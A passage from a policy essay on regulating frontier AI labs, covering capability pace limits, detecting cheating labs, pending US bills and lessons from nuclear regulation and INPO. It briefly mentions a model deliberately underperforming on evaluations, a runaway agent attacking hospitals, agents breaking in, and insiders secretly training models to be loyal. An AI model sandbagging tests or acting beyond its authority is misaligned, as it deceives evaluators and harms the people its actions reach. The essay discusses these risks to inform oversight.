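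A limit on capabilities avoids this problem because it applies to the result. CAISI might decide that a model's score on a set of tests could rise by at most 10 points a quarter. If a lab trained a model that scored 18 points above its last one, it would have to keep the new model out of use for about five and a half months. The lab would still have the weights during that time, so the limit would depend on good security and on a ban on using the model to build the next one. Evaluators would also have to run the tests themselves, because a lab might hide progress by testing its model badly, or the model might deliberately do poorly.

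As with the compute cap, a single ceiling for all labs would let lab B catch up while lab A waited, but a limit on how far each lab could go beyond its own last model would keep A ahead.

Human oversight is even harder to quantify. Requiring a person to approve every change to the training code may not ensure careful review, because a reviewer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. Evaluators would need to check how often reviewers reject or rewrite changes, and sometimes plant an error to see whether reviewers notice.

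These numbers need regular adjustment. No known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden chose that figure in 2023, but leading labs passed it within a few years. Congress is too slow to revise such a figure, which is a good reason to leave it to CAISI. However, since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency can make decisions of great economic importance. SAFE's explicit mention of growth in capabilities would help CAISI in court. The draft may still leave a gap if it lets each company propose its own bound, because lab B would have an incentive to propose a loose one.

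A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would supply some of the measurements. It directs CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of the bill's leaders. The bill responds to the employees' July petition, which by then had more than 1,300 signers. It sets no limit, so it would be an easier first step for a Congress that is not ready to set one.

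#### Finding a lab that cheats

A very large training run is difficult to hide. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips, if each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city.

An inspector can see that a lab's chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers. Answering customers also takes huge numbers of chips, and much of modern training looks similar from outside because the model produces answers and learns from the good ones. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory and that labs keep a log of each training run, so that inspectors could check that the two match. The scheme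 needs trustworthy software on the chips and a register of who owns them, and it would take years to introduce everywhere.

Embedded evaluators could start much sooner. They can read the training schedule, talk to engineers and ask about a cluster that is said to serve customers but has none. Their access, combined with electricity records, would give a fairly high chance of detecting a large violation. A small team improving its methods on a few thousand chips would be much harder to catch, and such improvements can matter as much as a bigger training run.

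A regulator that can detect violations also needs penalties large enough to deter them. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set fines of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, a lab that broke a pace limit for 90 days would owe $90 million, less than 0.01% of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic hopes for. Barring the lab from releasing the illegally trained model would be a far better deterrent, because it would take away what the lab gained by cheating.

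#### When foreign labs continue

An American statute can keep a foreign model off the American market but cannot slow a training run in China. The limit would therefore need a rule for what happens as the American lead shrinks.

If Chinese labs are seven and a half months behind and American labs work at half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month. If Congress wanted to keep a three-month lead, the limit could last nine months. American labs would do four and a half months' worth of their usual work in that time, so the country would gain four and a half months for safety research. The limit would end earlier if foreign labs sped up and later if they slowed down or agreed to limits of their own.

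Such a rule would guarantee sceptics that the slowdown could not give China the lead. But someone would have to estimate the lead, and every American lab that wanted the limit lifted would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. The intelligence agencies know more about foreign labs than CAISI does and have no products to sell, so they are well suited to make the estimate even under a civilian regulator.

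### Eighteen months and the speed of releases

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it was signed. Even if Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, which would be extraordinarily fast, they would not start until 1 September 2028.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in early July 2026 and Astra on 3 September, about eight weeks later. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and had Mythos 5 by June. If both labs kept up that pace, each would release about nine more models between the signing and the day the standards took effect. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet covered the period up to September 2027, a year before the standards would take effect.

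The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Jacobs says this power is for stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which would cover a runaway agent that is already attacking hospitals. It might not cover a model that has only failed a biological trial, and for the first 18 months SAFE might be little better at stopping such a model than Anthropic's leaked draft. If the evaluators and incident reports are among the delayed measures, the secretary would also have to judge emergencies using only what the labs chose to reveal.

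The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators, write standards, ask for public comments and get through the first lawsuits. The CAISI+ plan also projected that reaching full strength would take more than 18 months. But some parts could start sooner. The agencies built the NSA's review in two months, and the Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department set up its testing programme within 90 days, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) notes. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, so the labs should soon have auditors who could send their findings to CAISI. Congress could require incident reports and access for evaluators after 90 days, and leave the full 18 months for the safety standards.

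### The chances in Congress

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. MONITOR was introduced on 3 December, only a month before that deadline, and the SAFE sponsors had not yet introduced their bill. All three are in effect proposals for the next Congress.

This Congress has produced many AI bills but few votes on them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,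 2026) reported that they were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill almost a year later. That bill is probably the Risk Evaluation Act.

Members of Congress also disagree about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a bipartisan bill that would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The agreement on Commerce among the three December proposals may therefore be less firm than it looks.

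Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the odds of hearings and perhaps of a House vote. But they will not have the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, or the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override a veto. Trump made his November statement against robust regulation on the day that Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline. Unless the White House changes its position, or another incident is frightening enough to force it to, the most likely route is a smaller measure attached to a spending or defence bill that the president needs to sign.

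SAFE has the strongest provisions and the only Republican sponsor, Maloy. FRONTIER may still be easier to pass, because it requires less of the labs and Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. If Obernolte returns to the bill, he may well want the preemption of state laws restored.

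## The nuclear precedent: state monopoly, licensing and mutual inspection

The December bills would have a civilian agency license or inspect privately owned AI labs. The US government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until the 1950s, and has licensed and inspected private nuclear power plants since then. After an accident in 1979, the electricity companies also began to inspect one another's plants. People have proposed versions of all three arrangements for AI.

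### A government monopoly with secrets from birth

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred the project's work to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium in bombs and reactors, under government control. Companies such as General Electric ran plants for the commission under contract, but they could not build reactors for their own business. A short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors today, calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

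The Act also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for energy. No official had to classify the information for it to be secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies from the moment somebody has the idea, even if that person has never seen a government file.

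The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly four years after Hiroshima. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, the philosopher Toby Ord drew a lesson for AI from this. He argued that rival teams would stay close behind the leader even with wartime security, so a lab should not put off its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system.

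The secrecy rule's hardest test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a Wisconsin magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance writer, had deduced this from unclassified sources. On 26 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin forbade the magazine to print the technical parts.

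Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which a later court could correct, while wrongly letting it publish might help to cause a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He also relied on the Act. The government had no comparable statute in 1971, when it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

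The ban held for about six months. Physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper then printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that described the secret. The government then dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret.

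A similar law for AI would give the government a clear legal basis for keeping the labs' cryptographic findings secret, which it does not seem to have now. Warren's reasoning would support such a law more strongly for model weights than for research papers. A reader of Morland's article still needed a large industry to build a bomb, but someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers. However, the ban ended once several outsiders could work out the answer for themselves. Rival labs could do the same, so secrecy would at best gain time. Warren thought this could be worthwhile because "time itself may be very important".

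### Proposals for a single national AI project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities at every mental task. The proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

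Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. Despite the project's name, then, the commission was not proposing a state monopoly. The labs would have kept their models and received public money to speed up their work, so the plan would not have coordinated their safeguards.

Congress has not created a Manhattan Project for AI, but the comparison has persisted. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the Energy Department's laboratories to speed up scientific research. AI companies can join as partners while remaining private.

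A few people want the government to own the labs. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in October 2026 that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction (Ackerman, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he stressed that he did not want to rescue the companies' owners. But the government would still have to compensate them, and at the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic hopes for, buying that company alone would cost more than a quarter of annual federal spending.

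#### What merging the labs would change

A single owner of labs A and B would care about their combined result, which in the original game is 6 if both hold back, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The owner would therefore hold both models back without a penalty or an inspector. No other arrangement removes the prisoner's dilemma so completely, at least inside the United States.

The most careful assessment of a merger is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. It gives two more arguments in favour. One project could pool all the labs' computing power, which might widen the lead over China and leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. It would also have fewer security systems to defend and would probably get the government's best protection.

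Both advantages depend on how China reacts. Suppose American labs would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and Chinese labs 7.5 months later. If a merger cut the American time by a quarter, to 9 months, the lead would grow to 10.5 months. But if China also merged its labs and cut its time by a quarter, it would get there in about 14.6 months, and the lead would shrink to 5.6 months. China would also have more reason to steal from a single project that held all the valuable technology. Forethought adds that a government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and that leaders who had justified it as a race against China would find it politically hard to pause.

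Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing labs can examine each other's models and expose wrongdoing, and each has to sell good products to stay in business, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself. A few insiders might secretly train those models to be loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. Congress could impose checks and balances on the project, but whoever controlled it might later ignore them.

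Gibbons compares the heads of today's labs to an American president, who alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. A merger of the labs would leave one head instead of about five, and that person would work closely with the president.

Forethought concludes that merging the labs is "probably net bad" but that anyone very confident either way is mistaken. It thinks the design of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. I find the objection about power convincing, because a regulator that binds all the American labs could also end the race between them, which is the merger's clearest benefit. Forethought suggests one such arrangement, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

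### Licensing, and an agency with two jobs

By 1954 American officials wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, partly for Cold War reasons. Congress replaced the 1946 Act with one that let companies build and run reactors under licence. A company needed a permit to start construction and a licence to operate the finished plant, and it had to show the AEC that the plant would be safe enough. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government would instead have to show that a model was dangerous.

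A burden like this works only if someone can measure the risk. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But a fire or flood can disable both at once, so engineers add the risk from such common causes separately. The NRC's objective is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, or less than about once a century across the 94 or so American reactors.

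Nobody can yet do this calculation for an AI model. If two filters each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests, together they may miss far more than 1 in 10,000, because a trick that gets past one may also get past the other. Unlike faulty pumps, attackers also keep trying until something works. A licensing agency for AI would therefore have to rely more on tests and judgment, and companies would have more room to dispute its decisions.

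Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes basing the requirements on computing power instead. Developers of the largest models would need risk assessments and approvals, and would need to pass another check before release. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but the proposal, like July's FRONTIER Act, could miss a small model with a dangerous skill.

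The AEC's greatest difficulty was its mandate under the 1954 Act to build weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. By the early 1970s many critics thought it favored growth over safety. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had neglected its environmental duties in licensing reactors. In 1972 some of the AEC's own experts publicly doubted that emergency cooling systems would work.

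The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry for about 20 years when, on 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law to split the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation on 19 January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department.

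The three December proposals risk repeating this mistake because they put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. A commerce secretary who blocks a model may be blocking a product the department is promoting abroad. An independent commission would have a clearer task but would take longer to set up.

A regulator's independence also needs defending. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the White House has directed the NRC to cut back oversight and put more effort into licensing. AI's electricity needs are part of the reason. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the labs' claims of urgent demand have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider long-established radiation standards.

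### How the utilities came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, two days after Warren's ruling, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a licensed nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there had noticed in time, but nobody made sure that those at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

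A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other utilities visits each plant. The team observes people at work and inspects equipment and records. It gives the managers a confidential report and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The industry's chief executives see one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, where a bad rating is embarrassing. If the plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the utility's senior executives and then to its board, according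 to 2011 slides published by CSIS, a think tank. Some members resisted during the first five years, and INPO responded by demanding more from them.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that the utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of INPO. The insurer also uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would lose its cover, and one with a poor rating can expect to pay more.

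INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as Congress's audit office noted in 1991 (GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*), but the NRC can fine a utility or close its plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect until the NRC became involved. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Trout, INPO then got the utility's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

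### How much safer INPO made the plants

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced more than 90 per cent in recent years. By the industry's count, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none by the late 1990s. In 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and credited it with part of this improvement, according to Camacho. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

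It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s many owners began selling power in competitive markets, which rewarded them for keeping their plants running.

The absence of another meltdown is limited evidence that American reactors are safe. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979. If the true risk were one meltdown in every 2,000 reactor-years, five times worse than the NRC's objective, about two meltdowns would be expected in that time, but the chance of having none would still be about one in seven. There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick, and that neither INPO nor the NRC had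 caught the damage.

A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide problems. After the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

### An INPO for AI labs

The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends learning from how nuclear power and aviation share safety information. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, think voluntary schemes modelled on the two industries could make use of the labs' own expertise. But the forum does not inspect or rate its members, and Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO.

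The White House accord already requires each lab to have an outside auditor, who reports only to that lab's board. The signatories could move towards INPO's system by having one body rate all of them and show the ratings to the six chief executives at their regular meetings. A chief executive might ignore an auditor's private criticism but find it harder to ignore having the worst rating when five rivals can see it.

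INPO's use of peer inspectors would be harder to copy. If one lab's engineers inspected a competitor, they would learn how it trains its models. The inspecting body would therefore need its own permanent staff, perhaps including former lab employees who had agreed not to join a rival lab for a year or two.

Trout would add a mutual insurer, owned by the labs, that covers only catastrophes, and a law requiring the largest developers to buy the cover. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which has an interest in such a law. But the case for compulsory insurance is sound, because a premium alone may be too small to change a lab's behaviour. If a lab had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, a fair premium would be $100 million. Halving the risk would save the lab $50 million a year, much less than it could earn by releasing a strong model a few months earlier.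 The insurer would have far more influence if it could refuse to cover a careless lab and the law stopped uninsured labs from operating.

Making AI companies share the cost of an accident would probably not be enough to get them to inspect each other. Since 1975 the law has required all owners of American reactors to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but they started inspecting each other only after Three Mile Island.

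Getting newcomers to join is a further problem. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. A start-up that has never run a reactor has no good record to protect and may see INPO as more bureaucracy. A new AI lab with a strong model and little reputation to lose would have the same reason to stay out.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The industry set up a safety centre the next year, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, although the commission had wanted an independent body. An AI version of INPO would need to be independent of the associations that lobby for the labs.

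### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| | State monopoly, from 1946 | Licensing, from 1954 | INPO, from 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who convenes** | The AEC | The AEC, then the NRC from 1975 | The utilities |
| **What triggers action** | Any work with fissionable material | An application to build or run a reactor | A scheduled inspection or an incident |
| **Which measures follow** | Government ownership and secrecy | Safety conditions, fines, closure | Ratings, advice, pressure on executives |
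| **Who is covered** | Everyone in the United States | All commercial reactors | Every nuclear utility, but few newcomers |
| **Legal authority** | The 1946 Act | The 1954 Act | None; membership and insurance contracts |
| **How anyone checks** | The government owns the plants | Government inspectors | Teams that include other utilities' staff |
| **How it ends** | Congress opened the industry in 1954 | The licence expires or the NRC revokes it | No end date |

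All three arrangements benefited from the fact that fissionable material is scarce, difficult to make and possible to weigh. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. That amount does not shrink as scientists learn more, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability does. If better methods triple what each operation achieves every year, as in the earlier example, a lab needs only 1/243 as much computing power for the same capability after five years. The same reduction would bring 25 kilograms of uranium-235 down to about 100 grams.

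Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed think that controls on chips could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. Others point out that chips give off no detectable radiation, and that copied model weights have no nuclear parallel. A thief can copy a model without changing the original, so the owner may never notice the theft, whereas stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the stock.

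The utilities also had much less to lose by cooperating. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies whose prices were set by state officials, so a company in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania without losing a customer. INPO survived when many plants later began to compete, which suggests that competition alone does not prevent mutual inspection from working. But safety also saved the plants money. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a reactor that avoids seven a year saves about $70 million. An AI lab may save money by preventing break-ins by its agents, but it loses sales when it holds back a model. An INPO for AI could therefore do a lot for security, testing and incident reporting, but much less for pacing.

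The government was also in a stronger position with nuclear technology than it is with AI. In 1946 it already owned the bomb factories, employed many of the leading scientists and had paid for most of the research. When it began to license private reactors in 1954, it knew more about them than the companies did. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the main AI researchers, inventions and investments are in private companies. A government takeover would depend on researchers who could resign, and a licensing agency would start out knowing less than the labs it regulates.

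Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful despite such differences, because researchers can also learn from it what will not work. The AEC was able to write its first licensing rules with scientists who had built reactors for the government. CAISI would have to hire many of its experts from AI labs or borrow them from the Energy Department's laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project.
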